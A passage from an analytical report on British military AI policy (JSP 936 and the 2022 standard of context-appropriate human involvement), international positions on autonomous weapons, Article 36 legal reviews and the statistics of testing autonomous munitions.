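The policy also says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. This promise is narrower than most readers would assume, because the policy calls weapons unacceptable only if they attack without context-appropriate human involvement, and preset limits are one form of involvement. For example, a munition that hunts for radars unwatched for an hour, inside an area its commander has chosen, would be autonomous under Directive 3000.09. Britain need not call it fully autonomous if the ministry considers the commander's limits appropriate.

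The promise therefore adds little to the standard, because any weapon that meets the standard is by definition not one that Britain has promised to avoid. Considering the human role improves on the 2017 doctrine, but a British minister can still truthfully deny that Britain has a kind of weapon that an American official would say it has.

The UK Ministry of Defence uses another definition in its AI directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Under this definition, an autonomous system acts on high-level goals from its operators and can choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. Its overall activity may be predictable while its individual actions are not. An "automated" system performs only pre-programmed actions. Britain might therefore class a ship's gun that fires at whatever meets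 fixed criteria as automated, while the United States classes it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

### What JSP 936 tells project teams to do

The 2022 policy consists largely of principles. In Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the ministry tries to turn them into instructions. The current public text, dated November 2024, uses "must" for what is compulsory and "should" for recommended practice. It applies to everyone in the ministry who works on a system containing AI, from early research to disposal.

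JSP 936 covers much more than weapons, including decision-support systems that the American Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that suggest courses of action to commanders, and language models used in personnel work. It excludes search engines and predictive text. JSP 936 might not cover a weapon that selects targets by simple fixed rules and contains nothing the ministry regards as AI, though the 2022 standard on human involvement would still seem to apply.

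The directive goes further on the human role than the main text of the 2022 policy. It requires human involvement to achieve "meaningful human control" over the operation and effects of an autonomous system, and requires people to be involved throughout the life of the AI. Their involvement must give them control over what the weapon does, so a team cannot comply simply by showing that people took part. It is odd that such an important requirement appears in a cover note and a footnote.

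Several of the compulsory duties bear on operators and commanders:

- Teams must take legal advice at the start of a project and whenever it becomes relevant later.
- They must tell the people concerned about any controls that keep the system's use lawful.
- They must consider how greater autonomy reduces the room for human decisions.
- Confidence in the system must match the reliance that people place on it, and those who own the risk must judge the evidence throughout its life.
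- When the ministry buys a civilian robot, the team must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, and test whether its performance drops.

Two other provisions would help an operator resist automation bias, but both are only recommendations. When software advises an operator, the team should identify other sources of the same information to show how far the operator depends on the machine. For components that carry a major risk or worse, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement at the appropriate level.

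The 2022 policy also forbids deploying a system without clear lines of accountability. The duty holder, the person answerable for the risk, should not accept that responsibility unless satisfied that he or she can exercise control in proportion to the risk. This is perhaps the most practical protection in the British rules because it gives a particular person grounds to refuse, but it works only if that person understands the weapon and can refuse without serious repercussions.

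Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The ministry says these officers must make sure their organisations have processes for meeting each of its ethical principles and a way to escalate problems. Suppliers must demonstrate competence and provide assurance about their products, including where the data came from, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*.

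### Where the duties give way

Britain's directive, JSP 936, allows exceptions to its mandatory requirements. Teams working on older AI need only align it with the directive as far as possible. When a team cannot meet a requirement for a particular use, the directive allows "tailoring", which means departing from the requirement, then assessing and managing the extra risk. Teams handle tailoring through a project's risk management, whereas an American waiver needs a top official's decision.

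The cover note describes the directive as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to comply are still in development. Under the note, teams that fall short should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. This candour is welcome, and demanding immediate compliance would probably have led to a good deal of box-ticking. But the note sets no deadline for compliance, and projects can continue in the meantime.

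The supporting material has since grown to include a handbook from the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's in-house centre of expertise, which Burges Salmon describes as taking practitioners through the life of an AI system. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, June 2026) goes through the directive's requirements and examines the practical problems of applying them. The public version of JSP 936 replaces references to several other policies with the words "extant internal policy", and the second part, which contains the guidance, is not public.

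JSP 936 provides for a review at least every two years, which made one due around November 2026.

### The hunting munition under British rules

The British approach would differ for the hunting munition in the American example, which chooses its own targets inside a marked area. The British Army could begin work on it without deciding how much freedom it should have. Army lawyers would advise at the start. The team would identify who owned each risk and, if it followed the recommendation, record why a munition that chooses its own targets was better than a piloted one.

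The army would then have to decide how a human would be involved. In open desert with few civilians, it might argue that a commander who sets a small area and a short search time has meaningful control. Near a town, it might conclude that an operator must watch the video and be able to call off an attack. If jamming would probably cut the radio link there, the operator could not supervise the munition live, and the army would have to narrow the limits, restrict the munition to other places or give up the idea. Before the munition entered service, the duty holder would have to be satisfied that the chosen form of control was sufficient.

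American officials ask many of the same questions, but Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons into categories that trigger a review by named officials, while the British documents start from the risk and setting of each project. Under the British approach, a dangerous weapon is less likely to get through by fitting an exemption, but it is harder for an outsider to tell whether a particular weapon is allowed before the ministry decides.

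### Is the standard too vague to bind?

Critics can object that the ministry itself decides what is "context-appropriate". Like the American directive, the 2022 policy sets no minimum for the human role, and it does not limit how long or how widely a weapon may search. JSP 936 explicitly avoids listing acceptable and unacceptable systems. It says that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and that most concepts could probably be delivered responsibly if teams follow the process.

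That last claim is hard to disprove. If a weapon turns out badly, the ministry can blame the team's choices, and if critics call a concept unacceptable in principle, it can answer that a better team might make it acceptable. The directive says that some concepts may be "fundamentally and intrinsically" undeliverable, but gives no example.

The ministry replies that the right degree of control varies with the setting, so no single fixed requirement would work everywhere. Requiring a person to approve every shot would disable a ship's missile defences, but a rule loose enough for the ship would be far too loose for a drone over a city. A list of permitted machines would soon go out of date as technology changed.

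This is a good argument against one universal rule but a weaker one against any fixed limits. The ministry could publish different minimums for different settings. It might require that a weapon searching where civilians live have a supervisor who can stop it, or that preset limits lapse after a certain time. Such minimums would still depend on context, and Parliament and the public could see when the ministry changed one. Project teams might welcome them too, since a vague standard can lead cautious officials to refuse things it permits.

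Preset limits also have a practical weakness that the policy does not discuss, which is that they work only if the weapon correctly identifies its location and target. In May 2026 two Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia. Western officials cited in a Financial Times report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima summarised, said Russian electronic warfare might have misled the drones into locking on to the wrong target. If so, enemy interference made the drones attack somewhere other than where people had chosen. A ministry that relies on preset limits needs to know how well they work under jamming.

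### Pressure to loosen the rules in 2026

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, an independent review that the government commissioned, made a shift towards autonomy and AI an "immediate priority" for the forces. The government endorsed all 62 of its recommendations (House of Lords Library, 2026). The review described modern forces as networks in which military systems make "decisions at machine-speed", which leaves some doubt about how many of those decisions a person could usefully take part in.

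On 20 February 2026 the ministry asked for evidence about the regulations that govern uncrewed and autonomous systems. It wanted industry's views on how to remove barriers to faster delivery, according to a British defence briefing, *Government Eyes 3% of UK GDP for Defence by 2029* (2026). This followed a promise in the government's defence industrial strategy to make regulation as permissive and simple as possible. The request concerned rules that slow companies down, not the human role in attacks, though a manufacturer could well regard a requirement for live supervision as a barrier.

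The debate about the human role became public at the end of May, when Al Carns, the minister for the armed forces, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human from the process when required, because adversaries will not accept the same constraints. Carns was referring to exceptional cases, and pointed out that some British missiles can already identify and engage targets with limited human intervention. According to To Vima, he also said his position did not contradict official policy.

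He was right about that if by "removing the human" he meant removing live supervision, which the 2022 policy already allows. If he meant that a weapon might attack without appropriate preset limits, the policy forbids it. The reported remarks do not make clear which he meant, and a minister who wants public consent for such weapons should specify.

Britain's 2022 policy does not require that humans always choose targets, but Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British defence officials were considering lifting such a requirement. The article quoted one official as saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". As in the United States, many people seem to believe in a rule that their government never made, and some officials now argue for relaxing it.

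Adversaries' behaviour is a strong reason to build weapons that survive jamming and react quickly, but it does not show that a force gains by knowing less about what its weapons will hit. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, warned in the same Financial Times report that removing people from targeting decisions could put heavy pressure on the existing legal framework.

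### What the Defence Investment Plan says

The British government published its spending plan for the armed forces on 30 June 2026. Four days later, MiGFlug's blog post *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) highlighted one sentence in the plan and claimed that at least some future weapons would make targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 81-page *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) contains no such sentence and does not discuss human control over attacks. The UK government's accompanying press release on drones, *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, does not discuss it either. The blog post does not quote the sentence it describes, and its sources include several news sites, so the claim may have begun as somebody's interpretation.

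Even if the sentence existed, it would not have been the change in policy that the post described. Britain has accepted since 2022 that a weapon may attack within preset limits without approval for each strike. The plan matters more for the weapons it funds, which include up to 24 armed autonomous drones to fly beside the army's Apache helicopters by 2030, a programme for autonomous fighter jets, and swarms of uncrewed systems that use AI. The plan does not explain what a person will do when any of them attacks. It says the new targeting network will connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors", but not whether the deciders are people.

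Two passages of the plan deal with policy. One promises a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and "clear policy frameworks" for dependable AI and its responsible use, which the ministry calls critical to keeping the trust of its own people, government and society. The other gives the Uncrewed Systems Centre, which opened in Swindon in June, a leading role on regulation, to create a "regulatory pathway for defence innovation". The current standard for human involvement is imprecise, and the new frameworks could clarify it, change it or leave it as it is. The plan doesn't indicate which, and Keir Starmer, the prime minister who launched it, had left office by late August.

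### The guardrails that Cole and Wilkinson propose

Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, soon signed two agreements on military AI. An August deal with Ukraine made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its systems on battlefield data. A September partnership with the United States covers AI and autonomy. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argued in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that rapid investment could undermine the security it is meant to provide. They wanted Britain to make testing mandatory, be open about how it carries out its plans, and help shape the international rules.

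Mandatory testing would strengthen the weakest part of JSP 936, which allows a project to go ahead while it is still planning how to comply. Software trained to recognise Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields is well suited to that war but may perform poorly in another landscape with different vehicles and civilian traffic. Operators need to know where a drone's recognition fails to set sensible limits for it.

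If the ministry won't set minimums for control in advance, it could partly answer the complaint about vagueness by describing afterwards what kinds of control it had considered appropriate for each type of weapon and setting. Such a summary need not reveal how any particular missile finds its target.

Cole and Wilkinson also worry about Britain's reliance on American technology, and report fears in Westminster of a "kill switch". British rules assume that British commanders and operators control the weapon, but a foreign supplier that can update or disable the software also has some control.

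Their article describes two recent attacks that show why it isn't enough to ask only whether a person is present. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths from such a weapon in that war. In the war with Iran, an AI algorithm reportedly identified a school as a target, allegedly using outdated data, and American forces struck it after human oversight failed to catch the error. Live supervision might have prevented the deaths in Ukraine. Preventing the school strike depended on whether the people checking the target had enough information and time to notice the error. Britain's requirement of meaningful control could cover both failures, if the ministry enforces it.

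### France, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia

France distinguishes between fully and partly autonomous weapons. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine acting beyond human control. In April 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning those that can change their own rules of operation, including the rules for engaging targets, and act without any assessment of the situation by commanders. The committee would accept partly autonomous weapons, which may identify and engage targets themselves, provided that commanders set their tasks and limit where and when they operate.

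The French position is clearer than the British one because its reason for rejecting a weapon does not depend on the word "appropriate". But it rules out only weapons that rewrite their own instructions, which few commanders would want. It would probably permit a munition that searches for radars inside a chosen area, although that munition is autonomous by the American definition.

Germany's governing parties took a similar position in their 2021 coalition agreement, rejecting lethal autonomous weapons beyond human control and promising to work for an international ban. The agreement was a political programme and gave officers no guidance on using a particular drone. The coalition collapsed in November 2024.

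The Dutch government has preferred the phrase "meaningful human control", which its official advisers recommended in 2015. In 2022, responding to further advice, it supported banning weapons that operate outside such control and regulating the rest. The British directive, JSP 936, uses similar wording to set a goal that nearly any project can reach with enough work, whereas the Dutch use the phrase to define what should be illegal.

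In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, Australia described control as a system of successive safeguards, including design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures. This is realistic because the person who launches a weapon depends on all the earlier work, but there is a risk that people at each stage will assume someone else has provided the control.

| Country | Standard for the human role | Date and source | What it rules out |
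|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | 2012, kept in 2023; Pentagon directive | No type of weapon |
| Britain | Context-appropriate human involvement | 2022; ministry policy | Weapons without such involvement |
| France | Commanders assess the situation and set the limits | 2021; ethics committee's advice | Weapons that can change their own rules and act without commanders' assessment |
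| Germany | Human control | 2021; coalition agreement | Lethal autonomous weapons beyond human control |
| Netherlands | Meaningful human control | 2022; government response to advisers | Weapons outside such control |
| Australia | Control through safeguards at every stage | 2019; paper for UN talks | No type of weapon |

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia have all had new governments since these statements, and their present ministers may not feel fully bound by them. Semafor reported in June 2026 that other NATO countries were debating whether to relax their limits. They could buy many autonomous weapons without changing their stated positions, because none of the positions in the table clearly requires a person to approve each attack. Any loosening may therefore appear first in the areas, search times and targets that commanders are allowed to choose, which governments seldom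 publish.

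## Legal review of new weapons

A government can change its own policy on human control, but it remains bound by the law of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when a state begins to study a weapon and continues through development, purchase and entry into service. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, adds that a buyer cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or on another state's review.

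### Who has to review weapons

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, but few seem to comply. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Governments usually keep reviews secret, so more countries may conduct them than are known to, but outsiders cannot judge how thorough the reviews are. No international body checks them, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2015) found no established standards for them. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) recorded that some governments would rely on wider use of reviews while there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, but the lack of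 checks and standards weakens their case.

The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. Its policy of reviewing weapons is older than the protocol. The Pentagon's directive on the law of war, 2311.01, requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Buchan thinks the United States still has a narrower legal duty, because every state must "ensure respect" for the law of war and so must at least check a weapon before fielding it. Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, infer a similar responsibility in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. If no such duty exists, a defense secretary could abolish the reviews by amending the directive.

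American reviews also cover less. Article 36 extends to "means" of warfare, which lawyers usually take to include equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan includes Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in this group because they suggest people and buildings to attack, even though officers make the final decisions. On that reading, Britain must review such decision-support systems before using them. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so software that recommends targets may not be covered by either Directive 3000.09 or the weapons review unless it is an integral part of a weapon.

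In Britain, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham conduct the reviews on behalf of the ministry's central legal office. In the US Army, the National Security Law Division conducts them on behalf of the judge advocate general, the army's most senior uniformed lawyer.

### What the reviewers ask

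Reviewers need the weapon's specifications, test results, computer modelling and evidence of how it injures people and affects the environment. For a weapon that uses AI, they also need to know how its developers trained it. Because the reviewers are lawyers, they usually depend on engineers, doctors and sometimes the manufacturer's staff to interpret this material.

American reviewers then ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries beyond what a military purpose requires, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, so that nobody could direct it at a particular military target, and whether it belongs to a category that the law bans, such as chemical weapons. A party to the protocol must also test the weapon against every other international rule that binds that state, including human rights and environmental law. In both cases reviewers consider the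 weapon's expected use rather than every possible abuse, so a rifle does not fail because a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it.

The reviewer can clear the weapon, clear it with limits, or find that no lawful use exists. For example, Buchan says a reviewer should permit an autonomous incendiary weapon only against structures and vehicles with nobody present. Commanders receive such limits through the rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures.

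### Why autonomy strains the review

A shell behaves much the same in a desert as in a city, so a reviewer who knows its accuracy and blast knows most of what matters. An autonomous weapon's behaviour also depends on its software, its training data and what its sensors encounter. The three American questions barely cover these factors. The hunting munition described earlier would almost certainly pass, because it carries an ordinary warhead, belongs to no banned category and can, in the right conditions, attack only a tank. Any serious doubt would be about where, when and against what the army may use it, so the limits on its use are the most important part of the review.

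Tests in open desert might show that the munition hardly ever mistakes anything for a tank. Those results would be poor evidence of how often it might attack a bus, excavator or rubbish truck in a city, where such vehicles are often half hidden behind buildings. Even if it recognised tanks perfectly, attacking one parked beside a bus queue could be unlawful, because the principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander normally makes that judgment shortly before the attack. If the munition searches unwatched for an hour, the commander has to make it in advance for every place the munition might strike.

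Buchan proposes that reviewers tell commanders the conditions in which a weapon works. In one of the article's examples, tests show that a driverless vehicle with a machine gun can tell soldiers from civilians when it moves slowly over firm ground in good weather, but does much worse at speed, on rough ground or in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist to keep the vehicle out of the conditions in which it does worse. Buchan quotes experts at a 2023 meeting in Sydney, who stressed that users and their legal advisers must know the conditions for which reviewers cleared a weapon. Eight states, including Britain and the United States, sent experts to a second Sydney meeting in April 2024, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024).

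Even a good checklist would leave other difficulties. Training data may be narrow or biased, and an enemy might disguise a school bus so the software mistakes it for a military transport. Because neural networks are so hard to explain, Buchan worries that a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". This worry seems overstated where the tests closely match the conditions of use, because many realistic trials are good evidence even if nobody can explain the results. It is much more serious when conditions change, since nobody can then say which part of the record still holds. If engineers cannot satisfy the reviewers, Buchan would confine the weapon to defence or to predictable surroundings, require direct human control throughout, or keep it out of service.

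Reviewers in Britain may also see a weapon late. Sari and Evans note in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that much military AI now starts with companies, which have no duty to ensure their products comply with the law of armed conflict. They also criticise the Ministry of Defence for publishing detailed ethical guidance on AI but remarkably little on the law.

### When changed software needs another review

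Weapon software can change every week, and standards differ on which changes require a new legal review. The British ministry promises a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. In the US Army, if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion becomes invalid and lawyers must write a new one. Buchan reads Article 36 as requiring a new review after a material change. On this reading, cyber software altered to pursue attackers into their own networks would need one, but a drone made lighter would not.

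McKee and Colclough describe a harder case from a symposium in May 2025. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks. Engineers update the software, perhaps within hours. The weapon's purpose is the same, so a commander could argue that the old legal opinion still stands. But the update could change the risk to civilians, because software that has learned to recognise a tank under a pile of tyres might also mistake a truck carrying tyres, or the tyres that farmers use to weigh down silage covers, for a tank.

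The two lawyers doubt that the Army's central office could keep pace with such changes in a war like Ukraine's. They suggest letting lawyers in fighting units write preliminary reviews, using AI screening to help the central office handle urgent cases faster, and letting theatre headquarters approve modifications to weapons the central office has already reviewed. The last idea is the most promising, because the first review could state which changes the theatre may approve. For instance, it might allow updates to the weapon's data on what listed tank types look like, but send any new class of target back to the central office. However, Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers can properly review complex AI in the field, where they may have no engineers to consult. A unit's lawyer may also feel pressure to approve a weapon the commander badly wants.

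A weapon that learns while in service is even harder to review, because no single update marks when it changes. Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons over their whole life. Buchan thinks the law requires a new review only after a material change. But many small adjustments, none of them material, can add up to a material change. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance in the treatment of cyber weapons, which also evolve after their first review. One practical solution would be to set limits on error rates at the first review, test the weapon regularly, and review it again whenever it exceeds a limit.

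A change in the law can also require a new review. If governments adopted a treaty on autonomous weapons, its parties would have to re-examine the weapons they already owned.

### Ten days for counter-drone weapons

The counter-drone memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 sets a ten-day target for legal reviews and limits repeat safety reviews of the same system for the same use. It also requires the services to share completed legal reviews. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov. When tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to issue interim approvals while they finish the paperwork.

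The memorandum also requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to send written reasons for any refusal to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If they do not answer a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

The first version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance said that a deputy general counsel, a senior civilian lawyer, would coordinate legal help and assist with reviews before fielding. A corrected copy dated 5 November drops this role and sends completed reviews to the general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). The Pentagon did not explain the change to the reporter. The general counsel's office still receives the reviews, but they now pass through the task force, whose purpose is to get counter-drone systems into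 use quickly.

There is a good case for reviewing counter-drone weapons quickly. Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. In January 2026 the Pentagon's internal watchdog issued a warning, the DoD Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth as writing that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection. Many counter-drone weapons are also legally simple. Ten days should be enough to review a radio jammer, or a gun that another service has already reviewed.

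An interceptor that uses a neural network to tell a hostile drone from a light aircraft may well be exempt from senior review, in which case more depends on the ordinary legal and safety checks. The ten days for legal review start only when the lawyers have the information they need, which protects careful work as long as they are willing to say when the test data are inadequate. But the corrected memorandum tells officials to record a delay as a "risk of inaction". It also asks commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon, but officials must explain a delay in writing and apparently need not explain an approval given too quickly. Reusing an earlier approval carries a similar risk. An approval for a remote desert base should not count as the "same use" at a base beside a civilian airport, even if the hardware and software are identical.

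### What the dismissals of military lawyers changed

On 21 February 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought nominations for new judge advocates general, who lead the lawyers responsible for reviewing new weapons. This in effect dismissed Joseph Berger of the Army and Charles Plummer of the Air Force. The Navy's acting chief lawyer, Lia Reynolds, was also to be replaced, according to Verdict's *Let's Kill All the Lawyers* (2025). Hegseth said the department wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks", as quoted in JURIST's *JAG Firings Spark Concerns About US Military Legal Oversight* (2025). Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden, called the replacements a skirmish in a "war against the rule of law".

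The dismissals did not change the rules on weapons reviews. McKee and Colclough, writing afterward, described the same directives and the same Army office. But that office clears weapons on behalf of the judge advocate general. Hegseth replaced that officer and publicly linked the decision to lawyers who get in the way. That could make reviewers more reluctant to refuse a weapon or impose an inconvenient limit. No such case is public, but reviews are secret, so one would be hard to detect.

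The reorganisation that followed may affect reviews more directly. The Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 11 March, recommends that uniformed lawyers handle the law of armed conflict and civilian lawyers handle acquisition. A weapons review applies the law of armed conflict to an acquisition, and the memorandum does not assign it to either group. It tells the services to preserve the independence of the judge advocates general and lets them depart from the suggested division. In Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026), serving and former military lawyers said they feared weaker legal oversight. Experts warned in Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026) that the changes could reduce the number of experienced lawyers.

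According to the memorandum, the military is short of lawyers for combat work because they are doing jobs that civilians could do. Yet the administration has used about 600 of them as immigration judges and special federal prosecutors, and in June the Senate advanced a measure to investigate this (Ioanes, 2026, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*). Most of the 600 probably never reviewed weapons, which is specialist work, but McKee and Colclough's plan to have lawyers in fighting units write the first reviews would need many more lawyers able to do it.

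## Testing before and after fielding

The lawyers who review a new weapon and the officials who approve it depend on testers for many of their facts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, describes two main stages of testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). In developmental testing, the manufacturer and government engineers look for weaknesses in the design before production starts. In operational testing, the government finds out whether the weapon works in realistic conditions, normally before buying it in quantity. American forces also run live-fire tests of how well a weapon destroys its targets and survives attack.

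Autonomy makes testing harder both before and after fielding. If a soldier chooses the target, testers mainly have to show that the weapon hits what the soldier selected. If software chooses it, they also have to test the software's choices. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that some of the responsibility for safety then shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

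### What the tests must show

An autonomous weapon has to recognise targets without mistaking other things for them, and testers measure these two abilities separately. Recall is the share of real targets that the software recognises, and precision is the share of the things it identifies as targets that are real targets. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test plans to include such measures.

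Precision on a test range can be a poor guide to precision in war. Suppose the hunting munition described earlier recognises 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian trucks for tanks. On a range with 100 of each, it would pick out 90 tanks and one truck, a precision of nearly 99 per cent. On a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 trucks, it would pick out nine tanks and ten trucks, so most of its choices would be wrong. A commander therefore needs to know how often the munition mistakes trucks for tanks and roughly how many trucks are in the area.

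Developers could also fit their software to the test, even unintentionally. The manual therefore requires testers to withhold from developers a set of data that includes unfamiliar examples and false or misleading inputs.

Testers must also try to deceive the weapon. The manual lists several methods, including evasion (feeding the sensors something that fools the software) and data poisoning (tampering with the data that developers train it on). For the hunting munition, testers would need to jam its satellite navigation, send it false positions and set out decoys. A safe response might be to abandon the search and come down on empty ground. If it kept searching without knowing where it was, it could leave the area the commander had set.

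Whether a weapon can be stopped in time depends partly on its operator. Virtus, a loitering munition made by the German company Stark, flies at up to 250 kilometres an hour, according to The Jerusalem Post. At that speed it covers about 200 metres in the three seconds an operator might need to notice a mistake and react, so a stop button that works in the laboratory could be useless in the final dive. The manual requires testers to assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

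The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI. The department plans to add them when test methods mature. Directive 3000.09 still requires rigorous testing of weapons that use these techniques, but operational testers have no detailed procedure to follow.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose an army wants to show that fewer than 1 engagement in 1,000 goes wrong. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the weapon would pass any one trial with probability 0.999, and n independent trials in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. Testers want a run so long that a weapon this bad would get through it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

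0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

An army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that test. This doesn't mean that a weapon that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. Statisticians estimate the number of trials needed by dividing three by the failure rate they want to rule out.

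The number rises quickly if anything goes wrong:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to claim fewer than 1 in 100 | Trials needed to claim fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| One | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| Two | About 630 | About 6,300 |

At ten live engagements a day, 3,000 trials would take 300 working days. Thirty successful trials might make an impressive demonstration, but they rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10. Even a weapon that fails on average once in 10,000 engagements has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials, and its testers would then have to extend the series to about 4,700.

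Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. A force that launched 20,000 such munitions could expect about 20 engagements to go wrong. The number that would kill civilians depends on where the force uses the weapon, so a single figure for all settings would mean little.

### Terrain, enemies and updates

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the weapon's future use. If testers fly the munition 3,000 times over the same tanks in the same field, the results may not show how it will perform elsewhere. Weather, terrain, traffic, friendly forces and enemy action can combine in billions or trillions of ways, according to the Department of Defense guidebook.

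An average can also hide how little testing was done in the places that matter most. If the army runs 2,850 trials in open country and 150 in towns, and all succeed, the total supports a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 for the same mixture of settings. But the 150 urban trials alone support only a claim of fewer than about 1 in 50. A commander who intends to use the munition only in towns should go by the 1 in 50 figure.

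Enemy commanders look for conditions in which an autonomous weapon fails and try to reproduce them, so a failure can be more common in combat than in testing. Testers could reasonably call a failure rare if the disguise that causes it turns up once in thousands of random trials. But if the enemy discovers that disguise, it may be on every vehicle within a month.

Software updates raise a similar difficulty because, strictly speaking, 3,000 trials of one version are evidence only about that version. Testers can repeat selected trials to see whether anything has got worse, and Directive 3000.09 requires them to check that a change hasn't weakened critical safety features. But nobody can run 3,000 live engagements after every weekly update. The guidebook recommends isolating critical from noncritical software, which could spare testers from starting again when engineers change something unrelated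 to targeting.

### What simulation and monitoring can add

Simulation allows far more tests than any range can run. The Department of Defense guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and examine the software's decisions in trillions of scenarios. Testers use them to find where the software begins to perform poorly, then concentrate their expensive live trials there. If the live results disagree with the simulation, they correct the simulation and repeat the process. GAO reported that the US Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges, partly so that it can test in weather that the real range doesn't have that day.

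A million simulated engagements are weaker evidence than a million real ones because the simulator may be inaccurate. If it represents farm machinery poorly, the munition may pass every run and then attack the first real tractor it meets. Live trials must check the simulator's accuracy, but the number of trials limits what they can show. If 300 live trials all match the simulation, they show only that the two disagree in fewer than about 1 case in 100.

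Outside analysts want the Pentagon to share this work more widely. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends giving testers and contractors common simulation tools that have already been validated. It also recommends that contracts require disclosure of which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not miss "hidden AI".

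A runtime monitor is a separate program on board the weapon that watches the main software and intervenes if it is about to do something unsafe. The guidebook says that officials can accept weaker evidence about the rest of the system if the monitor has been validated. This makes sense for limits that are simple to check, such as the edge of the search area or the end of the search time, but it is less persuasive for identifying targets. A monitor for that task would have to reliably tell a tank from a tractor, which is the hardest part of the problem, and would itself need thousands of trials.

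The Department of Defense manual requires testers to support monitoring after fielding, including timely detection of data drift, which happens when the conditions a weapon meets move away from those in its training data. Its examples of safeguards include automatic alerts and a return to earlier software. Service use can provide far more trials than a test range, but it reveals mistakes only after they have caused harm. Loitering munitions are especially hard to monitor because they destroy themselves, often after jamming has cut the video. Unless the munition sends back its last images or someone inspects the site, what it hit may remain unknown.

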